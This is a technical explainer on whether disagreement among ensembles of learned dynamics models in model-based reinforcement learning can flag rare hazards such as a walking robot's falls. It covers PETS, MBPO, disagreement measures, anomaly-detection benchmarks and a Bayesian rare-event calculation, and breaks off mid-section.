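# Ensemble disagreement in learned dynamics models as a detector of rare hazardous transitions

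## What does an ensemble of dynamics models predict, and what does its disagreement measure?

Ensemble disagreement is how much several neural networks, all trained for the same prediction task, differ in their predictions for the same input. It is used in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and also learns a model of its environment, so that it can try out actions in the model before taking them in the world. When the networks disagree, engineers usually infer that the training data were too sparse to determine the prediction. This inference matters most for hazards such as a robot's fall, which may appear in the data once in thousands of steps or not at all.

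A transition is one step of the environment, recorded as a state, an action and the next state. For a walking robot, the state might include the joint angles, the speeds and the height of the body, and the action might be a set of motor torques. A dynamics model is a function learned from transitions that takes the current state and action and predicts the next state or a distribution over it. Feeding its prediction back in as the next input, together with a new action, produces a rollout, a chain of predictions that can run for one step or for hundreds. An error in an early step affects the input to every later step.

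A planner searches rollouts for actions with a high predicted reward, and this search makes the model's errors more harmful than they would be in plain forecasting. Suppose 1,000 candidate action sequences all have a true value of 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average, and the planner will pick that candidate because the model overestimates it the most. Similarly, a model trained without any record of falls may predict no penalty for a shortcut along a ledge, and the planner then chooses the shortcut because it is faster.

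Researchers call this model exploitation. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as an inequality in which the return in the real environment is at least the return in the model minus a gap C. The gap grows with rollout length and with the worst mismatch between model and environment in the region where the agent uses the model. An agent can therefore keep the gap small by using short rollouts, which makes its decisions short-sighted, or by using the model only where it is accurate, which requires some sign of where that is.

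### One network: a mean and a variance

The usual building block is a probabilistic neural network. For each dimension of the next state it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², which together define a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Training adjusts the weights θ of the network so that the next states in the data become as probable as possible under these distributions. The loss that Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, minimise is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, up to constants. For a state s with a single dimension and an action a, summed over the N transitions in the data, it reads:

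$$\text{loss}(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\left(\mu_\theta(s_n,a_n)-s_{n+1}\right)^2}{\sigma_\theta^2(s_n,a_n)}+\log \sigma_\theta^2(s_n,a_n)\right]$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so a larger variance makes this term smaller. The second term is the logarithm of the variance, which grows as the variance does. For an error of 10 mm, a predicted variance of 100 mm² gives a loss of 1 + ln 100, or 5.6. The loss rises to 7.2 at a variance of 25 mm² and to 6.2 at 400 mm². It is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Over many similar transitions, the best variance is the average squared error of the mean prediction, although training can stop well short of that optimum. The predicted variance can also differ from place to place, and may be small on a flat floor and large on gravel.

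The variance that the network outputs estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome that remains when the state, the action and the dynamics are known. It is a poor indicator of where the network lacks training data, because the loss does not constrain the variance at inputs outside that data. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or grow toward infinity at such inputs. They bounded the variance by the lowest and highest values found on the training data, which prevents these extremes but adds no information about the unfamiliar inputs.

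The Gaussian shape also restricts each prediction to a single peak. Chua and colleagues defend it as reasonable if the randomness in the system has a single mode, but the outcome has two modes when a robot could either keep walking or fall over on a given step.

### Several networks: what the members share and where they part

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several probabilistic networks and combining their predictions, as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. In work on dynamics models, each network is called a member and the set is called a probabilistic ensemble. The members normally have the same architecture and loss, but they differ because each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different random order.

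Many designs also train each member on its own bootstrap sample, which consists of N transitions drawn at random with replacement from the dataset's original N. Some transitions appear more than once in a member's sample, and for large N about 37% of the originals do not appear in it.

The loss pushes every member toward the same prediction where data are plentiful, but it doesn't constrain predictions where there are no data. There, each member's prediction depends on its starting weights, the course of its training and how it happens to extrapolate. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, drawn from two intervals with a wide gap between them. Networks trained on bootstrap sets of these points agree near the data and tend to diverge away from them. This spread is the disagreement, and it serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from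 lack of knowledge and which more data would usually reduce.

A standard identity, the law of total variance, puts the two kinds of uncertainty side by side. Pick one of N members at random and draw a next state from its Gaussian. The variance of the result is

$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{average predicted noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mu_i-\bar\mu\right)^2}_{\text{variance of the members' means}}$$

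where μ̄ is the average of the members' means.

Suppose five ensemble members predict the change in a robot's height over one step, with means of 0, 1, −1, 2 and −2 mm, and each predicts a noise variance of 100 mm² (a standard deviation of 10 mm). The variance of the means is (0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/5 = 2 mm², so disagreement makes up 2% of the total variance of 102 mm². If the means were instead 0, 40, −40, 80 and −80 mm, with the same noise, the variance of the means would be 3,200 mm², or 97% of a total of 3,300 mm². An engineer would conclude that the members have learned the same thing about a slightly noisy step in the first case, but almost nothing in common in the second.

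The split predates its use with ensembles of this kind. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives it for a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. The paper also gives an entropy version, in which the epistemic part is the total entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy that remains once the weights are fixed. This difference equals the information that a new observation would give about the weights. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) applies the variance form to Gaussian predictions with the same two labels.

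Experiments by Depeweg and colleagues show why it is useful to separate epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty. One test system, wet-chicken, has noisy dynamics on a square, with an edge beyond which the agent is thrown back to the start. After training on 7,500 random transitions, the network had its highest epistemic uncertainty in a corner beside that edge, although the data were scarcest in a different corner. The dynamics near the edge are harder to learn, so the same number of examples leaves the network more uncertain there. This suggests that epistemic uncertainty does not simply measure how few examples are nearby. Total uncertainty did not show this pattern. When the researchers used epistemic uncertainty to choose which new data to collect, the model reached a test log-likelihood of 1.18 after 150 rounds, compared with 0.57 when they used total uncertainty. On a simpler problem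 with two-peaked noise, the two criteria performed almost equally well.

For an ensemble, the sum follows from arithmetic on the members' outputs, but the labels are an interpretation. They hold to the extent that the members are a fair sample of the dynamics consistent with the data, and five networks with one architecture and largely overlapping data may not be such a sample. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) gives the same formula for samples from a Bayesian network and describes the decomposition for deep ensembles as "less straightforward".

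### PETS: planning with particles

Chua and colleagues built the algorithm that made probabilistic ensembles a standard tool of model-based reinforcement learning. They named it PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. It learns no policy, that is, no fixed rule from states to actions. It plans afresh at every step:

1. Run a random controller for one trial and store the transitions.
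2. Draw five bootstrap sets from the store and train one probabilistic network on each.
3. At the robot's current state, propose a batch of action sequences. PETS uses the cross-entropy method, a search that draws candidates from a distribution and then shifts the distribution toward those that scored best.
4. For each sequence, make 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and move each particle forward step by step. At each step a member supplies a Gaussian and the particle jumps to a random draw from it.
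5. Score the sequence by its total predicted reward, averaged over the 20 particles, and return the scores to the search.
6. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, record the real transition, and go back to step 3. When the trial ends, retrain the ensemble on the enlarged store.

PETS has two ways to choose which member moves each particle in step 4. The TS1 variant draws a random member for each particle at every time step. TS∞ (TS-infinity) keeps the same member for a particle throughout the rollout.

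The choice between TS1 and TS∞ changes how disagreement accumulates. If the members with means of 0, ±40 and ±80 mm keep those biases for ten steps, the standard deviation under TS∞ grows tenfold, from 57 mm to 566 mm, because each trajectory repeats one member's bias. Under TS1, the biases of successive members partly cancel, and the standard deviation reaches only 179 mm.

TS∞ fits the assumption that the true dynamics are unknown but stay the same over time. It also keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate, so that at the end of a rollout the variance among particles that share a member reflects noise, and the variance between the members' averages reflects disagreement. TS1 mixes them. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, TS1 rollouts from an ensemble trained on a simple random walk considerably overstate the walk's randomness, because TS1 treats differences between members as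 noise in the environment.

By default, PETS does not compute a disagreement score, penalize disagreement or veto actions because of it. Disagreement affects planning only through the average in step 5. Suppose that under TS∞ four of the 20 particles follow a member that predicts a fall, worth −100, while the other 16 follow members that predict an ordinary outcome, worth 10. The average is −12, and the planner will probably choose another action. If that one member instead predicts a reward of 200, the average is 48, and disagreement has made the action more attractive. If the members disagree only about something that does not affect the reward, the average does not change. Chua and colleagues mention that epistemic uncertainty could direct exploration toward states worth learning about, but they left this for future work.

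Researchers adopted ensembles because they performed well. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, both leading model-free methods. When Chua and colleagues compared variants of PETS, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simplest, and single deterministic networks did worst. The method of moving the particles made only a minor difference. These results measure average reward on simulated tasks, which can improve because of less overfitting early in training, even if the ensemble has no skill at detecting rare events.

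### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

The second algorithm that much later work builds on is model-based policy optimization, or MBPO (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019, *When to Trust Your Model*). It trains a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, largely on transitions that the ensemble generates.

The agent acts in the real environment and stores the resulting transitions. At intervals it retrains an ensemble of seven bootstrapped probabilistic networks on this store. After each real step it draws 400 states at random from the store, starts a rollout from each, and lets the current policy choose the actions for k steps. At each of those steps it picks a member at random to predict the transition, as TS1 does. The generated transitions go into a second store, from which the policy learns with 20 to 40 updates per real step. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*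 (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) describes the implementation that became common, in which only the five members most accurate on held-out data take part in the rollouts.

MBPO differs from earlier algorithms in where its rollouts start. Earlier algorithms ran the model from the beginning of the task, so a long task needed a long rollout, and errors accumulated. MBPO starts every rollout from a state the agent actually visited, so even a late stage of the task is only a few predictions from real data. On a simulated hopping robot, the rollout length k rose from 1 to 15 during training. Janner and colleagues found that a constant k of 1 kept much of the benefit, that rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and that 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. On another benchmark, a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real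 steps as Soft Actor-Critic did after 3 million.

They also checked for model exploitation. For the hopping robot, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is good evidence that short rollouts curb exploitation on average, but weak evidence about rare hazards, because the returns can match closely even when the model omits an event that almost never occurs.

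MBPO uses disagreement even less than PETS does. Choosing members at random scatters the generated transitions a little, and the policy learns from all of them alike. A schedule fixes the rollout length k in advance, regardless of how much the members disagree. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) object that such a schedule assumes the model is equally accurate everywhere, which stops being true when the model extrapolates, if not before. Their algorithm and several others calculate a disagreement score for each predicted transition and use it to shorten the rollout or lower the reward.

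### Three ways to put a number on disagreement

Two of the three kinds of formula commonly used for such a score are the variance of the members' means and the largest pairwise difference between them. The variance is the second term of the decomposition above, summed over the dimensions of the state. The largest pairwise difference is the distance between the two means that lie farthest apart, $\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$. It responds more strongly than the variance to a single outlying member, and it does not depend on how the other means are arranged.

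The third kind compares whole predicted distributions instead of their means. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each member's Gaussian and the mixture of all of them. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The sum has no closed formula, which makes it awkward to use in a planner that must evaluate it millions of times. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore average a related quantity, which they call the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, over all pairs of members. For each pair, they construct an intermediate Gaussian, weighted toward the member with the smaller variance, and measure how far the two members depart from it. When both members predict the same noise variance σ², the divergence reduces to the squared difference of their means divided by 8σ².

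For the five-member examples, with a noise variance of 100 mm² throughout, the three measures give these values:

| Measure | Means of 0, ±1, ±2 mm | Means of 0, ±40, ±80 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of means | 2 mm² | 3,200 mm² |
| Largest pairwise difference | 4 mm | 160 mm |
| Geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.006 | 10 |

All three measures rank the cases alike, but they respond differently to a change in noise. If every member's noise variance rises from 100 to 10,000 mm², the divergence in the right-hand column falls from 10 to 0.1, because the gap of 80 mm is now smaller than the noise standard deviation of 100 mm. The other two entries do not change.

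Conversely, two members might both predict a mean of 0 mm, one with a noise variance of 100 mm² and the other with 10,000 mm². The first two measures would show no disagreement, but the divergence would be about 11. Only a measure that includes the variances can detect disagreement about how noisy a step is, rather than where it leads on average.

Names in the literature can be misleading. Lu and colleagues use "ensemble variance" to mean the total variance, including predicted noise. The algorithm MOPO bases its penalty on the largest noise predicted by any member, which does not measure disagreement. The similarly named MOReL uses the largest difference between any two members' predictions.

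### A robot that falls once in a thousand steps

An invented example can show how ensemble disagreement changes with the amount of data and the kind of model. A robot walks across a floor, and the models predict the change in its height over one step. On an ordinary step, the change has a mean of 0 mm and a standard deviation of 10 mm. With probability 1 in 1,000, the robot falls and its height drops by 1,000 mm.

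The true average change is therefore −1 mm. The true variance is close to 1,099 mm², a standard deviation of 33 mm. Ordinary wobble contributes about 100 mm² of this variance and the falls contribute the other 999 mm², so 91% of the variance comes from one step in a thousand.

Depending on the training data, the fall may be a rare outcome or may follow from an unfamiliar state. If the robot has crossed this floor many thousands of times, the state and action before the fall look like those before any other step. The fall is then a rare outcome, meaning a low-probability next state that follows a state and action the data cover well. By the definitions above, its randomness is aleatoric, however few falls the data contain, while ignorance of how often it happens is epistemic. If the robot instead steps onto wet tiles for the first time, it is in an unfamiliar state, meaning a state and action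 with few or no similar examples in the data. The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to the dry floor, and the records don't determine the corresponding figure for the wet one.

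## Can disagreement warn of a hazard that is absent from the data?

A hazard can be missing from the training data because it lies in an unfamiliar state, like the wet tiles, or because it is a rare outcome that has not yet occurred, like a fall on the dry floor. Disagreement can warn of trouble on the wet tiles because the members have no data there, so their predictions can differ. But if a thousand crossings of the dry floor include no fall, every member learns from the same accident-free record, and disagreement cannot warn that a fall is possible.

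### Why members differ in unfamiliar states

A very simple ensemble shows why predictions separate away from the data. Each member is a straight line that predicts the change in the robot's height from its walking speed v, and each fits its line to its own bootstrap sample of 1,000 steps without a fall. The speeds average 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and an ordinary step has 10 mm of noise, as before. The standard deviation of the members' predictions, in millimetres, is then approximately

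$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{(v-1)^2}{1000\times 0.1^2}}$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and the second from uncertainty about its slope. The members differ by 0.3 mm at 1 m/s and by 3.2 mm at 2 m/s, which is far outside the recorded speeds. The difference grows because a small difference in slope has a larger effect farther from the recorded speeds.

Neural networks can also differ because of their random starting weights. Suppose the robot has a wetness sensor that reads 0 on every training step. In ordinary gradient training, the update to a weight on this input is proportional to the input, so it is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. On the first wet tile, the sensor reads 1. Each member's own random weights on this input then affect its prediction, so the predictions differ.

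This scatter contains no information about water. The engineer can infer from it that the input is new, which is useful, but a harmless puddle and a slick of oil would produce the same disagreement if the sensor gave the same reading for both. Likewise, the spread of the straight lines at 2 m/s is 3.2 mm whether the robot runs smoothly at that speed or falls over, because the spread depends only on data from slower steps. If the robot falls, every line is wrong by about 1,000 mm. An engineer who uses disagreement as an alarm therefore has to compare it with its usual level, here 0.3 mm, and cannot infer the size of the danger from it.

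Members can also extrapolate in the same way. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The unused weights on the wetness sensor then shrink toward zero in all members. After enough training, the sensor no longer affects any member's prediction, and the whole ensemble predicts that wet tiles behave like dry ones. This is a simple form of ensemble collapse, which has several other causes. In models that work from images, compressing the image can also remove the new feature before any member makes a prediction.

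Frauenknecht and colleagues defend disagreement as a guide to where a model is accurate, "assuming sufficient model capacity". Straight lines do not meet this condition, because no straight line can describe a robot that walks steadily up to some speed and then falls. Their approach to safe exploration also treats danger separately from novelty. The engineer defines failure, and the algorithm avoids both those failures and the regions where the model is uncertain.

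### Early work on collisions

Robot navigation was an early use of the idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), which dealt with static obstacles, combined bootstrapped networks with dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network so that one network gives many slightly different predictions. According to the paper, dropout alone underestimates uncertainty.

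Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the approach to moving pedestrians. Their networks predict the probability of a collision instead of the next state. In a small illustrative test, all the obstacles in the training data were on the agent's right. When an obstacle was placed on the left, the networks predicted a mix of collisions and safe passages for headings that would have hit it, but the variance of their predictions was higher for those headings than for headings into free space. The planner uses a weighted sum of this variance, the expected collision probability and the time to the goal, so it tends to steer well clear of the unfamiliar obstacle.

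In this test, disagreement came close to signalling danger because the obstacle's position was new but the training data already contained collisions on the right. The ensemble members had therefore learned what leads to a collision, and their predictions could differ on whether the new situation would result in one. A network trained without any examples of collisions would have had no such basis for predicting one.

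### Hidden causes: ice that the sensors cannot see

Whether a hazard is a rare outcome or an unfamiliar state can depend on the robot's sensors. Suppose ice lies under 1 in 100 of a robot's steps and the robot falls on 1 in 10 of those icy steps, for an overall risk of 1 in 1,000 per step. If the robot can sense ice, it is in an unfamiliar state when it first steps on some, and disagreement may flag it. If it can't, its model receives the same input on ice as on dry floor and can only represent the falls as random, even though ice causes them.

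A better sensor would remove this apparent randomness, but more data of the same kind will not. Lütjens and colleagues describe the same difficulty with pedestrians, whose intentions a robot cannot observe. Even with infinite training, the robot will sometimes be unable to predict from an approaching person's path whether she will turn left or right.

A hidden cause is most dangerous when it is absent throughout training. A robot that learned to walk in summer meets ice for the first time in winter, and its risk on each icy step rises from almost zero to 1 in 10. Disagreement depends only on the observed state and the action, which look the same as they did in summer, so it does not change. It can rise only after the ice has a visible effect, such as a foot sliding or the body tilting further than it ever did in training.

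One response is to estimate the hidden cause and give the estimate to the model. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) does this for robots. It treats the dynamics as depending on a context that includes motor characteristics, disturbance forces and unexpected contacts. One component estimates an encoding of this context, and a world model uses the encoding to predict the next state. The system looks for anomalies by comparing both the estimate and the prediction error with their distributions in normal operation. This could reveal ice that no sensor detects directly, but only after the ice has affected the robot's motion.

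### Tests on changed dynamics

Researchers usually test such detectors by altering a simulator partway through an episode, for instance by making the robot heavier or jamming one of its motors. The recorded state normally doesn't include the robot's mass or whether a motor is jammed, so in many of these tests the cause of the change is hidden.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a detector that both 2026 benchmarks described below use for comparison. They trained a policy on each of four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, making the half-cheetah run, and two robot-arm tasks. They trained an ensemble of five bootstrapped probabilistic networks on 50 episodes per task. They then changed the body mass, distorted the actions or applied a constant force. Each change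 lasted from a random moment until the end of the episode.

Their detector, PEDM, measures prediction error, not disagreement. It draws 200 possible next states from each of the five members, compares them with the real next state once it is observed, and takes the smallest error among the 1,000 draws as its score. The researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

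For severe changes, PEDM scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on the four tasks. The strongest alternative, which measures distance to the most similar training transitions, scored between 0.65 and 0.93. For changes of about 1%, PEDM scored between 0.47 and 0.58, but these changes barely affected the policy's reward.

Haider and colleagues also tried the variance of the 1,000 draws as the score, which requires no knowledge of the real next state:

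| Task | Variance of the draws | Smallest prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Arm, pushing | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Arm, reaching | 0.48 | 0.89 |

On two of the four tasks, the variance was no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the members often make similar, overconfident errors on anomalous states. The cart and pole result also has a simpler explanation. The researchers report that the policy for this task corrects even strong disturbances and may never leave the states seen in training. The members would then receive familiar inputs and make similar predictions, while the real outcome differs from all of them. The comparison also does not isolate disagreement, because the variance of the draws includes predicted noise.

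In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured disagreement separately when they compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They used a single trained policy. Disagreement had a mean AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.874 for PEDM.

They also corrected a flaw in the usual way of scoring detectors. A detector's output can drift during an episode, which makes late steps look anomalous even when nothing has gone wrong. When the researchers labelled the later steps of fault-free episodes as faulty, disagreement separated them from the earlier steps with an AUROC of between 0.64 and 0.68. They therefore compared each step after a fault with the same time step of a fault-free episode. Haider and colleagues had compared steps before and after the change within one episode, so drift could have raised or lowered their scores.

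Later in the year, a larger study by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten independently trained policies in each. Its main comparison covers four faults, three that corrupt the recorded observations and one stuck actuator. Disagreement scored 0.864, PEDM scored 0.917, and the prediction error of a single deterministic network scored 0.911. Comparing predictions with what happened therefore helped considerably more than using an ensemble.

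The best detector in that study, which scored 0.958, also relies on the observed transition. It uses one network to predict the next state and another to predict the previous state from the next one, and it averages its score over 20 steps. The researchers recommend a version with only the forward network, which did about equally well.

Corrupted observations tend to look unfamiliar, so ensemble disagreement is well suited to detecting them. Faults that change only the dynamics are a harder test, and Mittag and colleagues report these separately for the environments that allowed them. One fault suddenly enlarges every change of state by a constant factor, and another increases the factor gradually. The table also includes a detector that uses no information about dynamics and measures only how far the current state is from the average training state, scaled by each variable's normal variation.

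| Environment and fault | Disagreement | Distance from usual states | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, sudden | 0.536 | 0.545 | 0.790 |
| LunarLander, gradual | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.729 |
| Acrobot, sudden | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Acrobot, gradual | 0.563 | 0.522 | 0.894 |
| Breakout, sudden | 0.843 | 0.835 | 0.727 |
| Breakout, gradual | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.667 |

In every row, disagreement scores within 0.05 of the plain distance measure. The gap between disagreement and PEDM is clearest in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, where a sudden change almost always shows up in the prediction error but barely affects disagreement. In Breakout, an arcade game that the agent sees as pixels, disagreement and the distance measure both beat PEDM, probably because the fault produces images unlike any in training. These results fit the view that disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs and responds to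 changed dynamics only when the change leads to such inputs.

Good scores on the easier faults are also weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about dynamics. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that has no ensemble and uses only two statistics, an average over the episode and similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard test suites it matched or beat contemporary detectors. It improved accuracy over strong baselines by about 5 percentage points on average and used about 600 times less computation. The researchers conclude that many kinds of anomaly show up in simple statistics of the trajectory.

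None of these benchmarks contains rare events like the walking robot's falls. Once a fault begins, it lasts for the rest of the episode, so the detector has many steps to notice it. In the six-environment study, with a threshold that gave false alarms on about 5% of fault-free steps, disagreement took an average of 27 steps to raise its first alarm, and PEDM took 12.5. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps would also flag 34.5% of normal steps with disagreement and 22% with PEDM. If those rates held where 1 step in 1,000 is hazardous, disagreement would raise about 363 false alarms for every true one.

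Prediction error is available only after the step, a drawback that AUROC does not reflect. That is soon enough to detect a motor that will stay jammed for an hour, but too late to prevent a robot from falling. A planner can use disagreement before it chooses an action, which may justify accepting a weaker signal as long as the hazard lies in an unfamiliar state.

### Rare outcomes: why the members agree that nothing will happen

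On the dry floor, the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step, so the probability of no falls in 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. An ensemble trained on 1,000 steps without a fall has only examples of ordinary steps to learn from.

With enough training, each member predicts a mean near 0 mm and a variance near 100 mm². The means differ by about 0.3 mm because of the bootstrap. A fall of 1,000 mm is 100 standard deviations from the mean, and a Gaussian gives it a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. All five members therefore agree closely that a fall is effectively impossible.

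The methods that make ensemble members differ elsewhere do not help on this floor. Bootstrapping only resamples recorded transitions, so it cannot produce a fall that was never recorded. Random starting weights matter little, because training on 1,000 examples of the same situation leads every member to the same prediction. Disagreement is lower here than almost anywhere else, so a planner that avoids disagreement would choose this floor over the unfamiliar tiles beside it, even if the tiles were safe.

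No formula for disagreement could solve this problem. Suppose a second floor is identical to the first except that the robot never falls on it. The accident-free records from the first floor, 37% of the total, have exactly the same statistics as records from the second. An ensemble trained on an accident-free record therefore gives the same disagreement whichever floor the record came from, and any other quantity that depends only on the data would also be the same. Even so, a method need not treat the risk as zero.

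### What an ideal reasoner would conclude

A simple Bayesian calculation shows how much doubt remains after the accident-free record. It assumes that every step has the same unknown probability p of a fall. It also assumes a uniform prior, written Beta(1, 1), under which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before seeing any data.

If the risk is p, the probability of n safe steps in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity and rescales the result, which gives

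$$f(p\mid n\text{ safe steps})=(n+1)(1-p)^n$$

This is the Beta(1, n + 1) distribution, and its mean is 1/(n + 2). The reasoner is 95% sure that the risk lies below

$$u=1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

After 1,000 safe steps, the mean is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%, and the upper limit u is 0.3%, well above the true risk of 0.1%. The reasoner puts the chance of at least one fall in the next 1,000 steps at 1,000/2,001, or almost exactly 50%, while the ensemble assigns it zero probability.

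The next table compares the reasoner with an idealised ensemble whose members fit the average of their bootstrap samples exactly. In every row, no fall has occurred.

| Safe steps | Chance of such a record if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Reasoner's mean risk | Reasoner's 95% upper limit | Spread of the members' means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 8.3% | 24% | 3.2 mm |
| 100 | 90% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.0 mm |
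| 1,000 | 37% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.3 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.010% | 0.030% | 0.1 mm |

The ensemble's disagreement and the reasoner's doubt both shrink as data accumulate, but they concern different quantities. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the average height change of an ordinary step. Even after ten steps, when the members differ by 3.2 mm, their spread gives no information about a drop of 1,000 mm.

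The reasoner does better because, unlike the ensemble, it starts with the knowledge that a fall is possible. This knowledge comes from the problem setup rather than the data. The setup divides outcomes into falls and safe steps, and its prior gives weight to risks above zero. A reasoner whose prior ruled out falls would predict none, however short the record, just as the ensemble does. A Gaussian process, a common Bayesian alternative to an ensemble, has the same problem if its noise model doesn't allow for falls.

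The exact figures depend on the prior. A uniform prior implies an average risk of 50% per step before the first observation, which is far too pessimistic for most robots. If the reasoner instead starts from Beta(1, 999), with an average risk of 1 in 1,000, its upper limit after 1,000 safe steps is 0.15% instead of 0.3%, but still above the true risk.

Engineers could try to give the ensemble the same knowledge by adding an output to each network for the probability of a fall. The networks could then represent a fall, but they would still have no prior for how likely it is. The standard training loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency, which is zero, so training pushes every member's prediction toward zero. Adding one invented fall and one invented safe step to the record would raise the best prediction to 1 in 1,002, the same as the reasoner's mean.

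Even the ideal reasoner does not detect the hazard, since it would reach the same conclusion on the floor where the robot never falls. With the same prior, it would also put an upper limit of 0.3% on the probability of any other accident that has not happened in 1,000 steps, such as the floor collapsing. Its advantage is that it gives a planner a probability, 0.1% or 0.3%, to weigh against the harm a fall would do, but someone still has to list the accidents worth considering.

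The Beta calculation also assumes that all steps are alike. If the reasoner counts the first wet tile as another step on the same floor, its upper limit there is 0.3%, but if it counts wet tiles separately, it has no data for them and the limit is 95%. The calculation doesn't determine how much evidence a thousand dry steps provide about a wet one. In an ensemble, the way the members generalise determines this, but only for the kinds of outcome they have learned to predict.

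## What happens to the signal once the hazard has been observed a few times?

Suppose the robot falls once in its 1,000 steps on the dry floor. A model can now learn from the fall, but in a probabilistic ensemble the fall mainly increases the predicted noise. The members' mean predictions differ only slightly more than before.

### One fall becomes wide noise

A member that exactly fits this record predicts a mean of −1 mm and a variance of 1,099 mm² (a standard deviation of 33 mm). These match the floor's true mean and variance because the robot's fall rate in this record happened to equal the true risk.

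The larger variance gives a much lower likelihood loss. If a member kept its old prediction of 0 mm with a variance of 100 mm², the fall alone would add 1,000²/100, or 10,000, to the loss, and the average over all steps would be 15.6, compared with 8.0 for the wider Gaussian.

The wider Gaussian still describes the floor poorly. The fall lies 30 standard deviations below the mean, so the model assigns a drop that large a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁹⁹. It also predicts that nearly a third of all steps will change the height by more than 33 mm, although only about 1 in 500 does.

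Whether this matters depends on how large a drop counts as dangerous. The model gives a drop of more than 100 mm a probability of 0.14%, which is close to the true 0.1% only by coincidence. For a drop of more than 500 mm, the true probability is still 0.1%, but the model's is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. The model has treated the hazard as noise with the wrong distribution. A planner that penalises predicted noise, as MOPO does, would still respond to the change, but it could not distinguish a floor with rare falls from one that is merely bumpy.

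The fall barely increases the disagreement between the means. The bootstrap now makes them differ by about 33/√1000, or 1 mm, compared with 0.3 mm before. This is still less than the 3.2 mm by which the straight-line models differed at an unfamiliar walking speed, so the floor where the robot has fallen still looks more familiar than that speed. Relative to the noise, the disagreement has not changed, because the variance of an average over 1,000 steps is a thousandth of the variance of one step both before and after the fall, so an engineer who monitors disagreement as a share of total variance would see no warning.

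### What the bootstrap preserves

The bootstrap leaves a second trace of the fall, because some members never train on it. Each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the fall, and a member's sample consists of 1,000 draws. The chance that a sample contains no fall is therefore 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. For a record with k falls in N steps, it is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^N\approx e^{-k}$$

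With one fall in the data and five ensemble members, there is a 0.7% chance that no member's sample contains the fall and a 10% chance that every member's sample does. In the remaining 89% of cases, some members train on the fall and others do not.

In a typical split, two samples lack the fall, two contain one copy and one contains two. The members' means are 0, 0, −1, −1 and −2 mm, and their predicted variances are 100, 100, 1,099, 1,099 and 2,096 mm². The means are almost equal, but the largest predicted variance is about 21 times the smallest.

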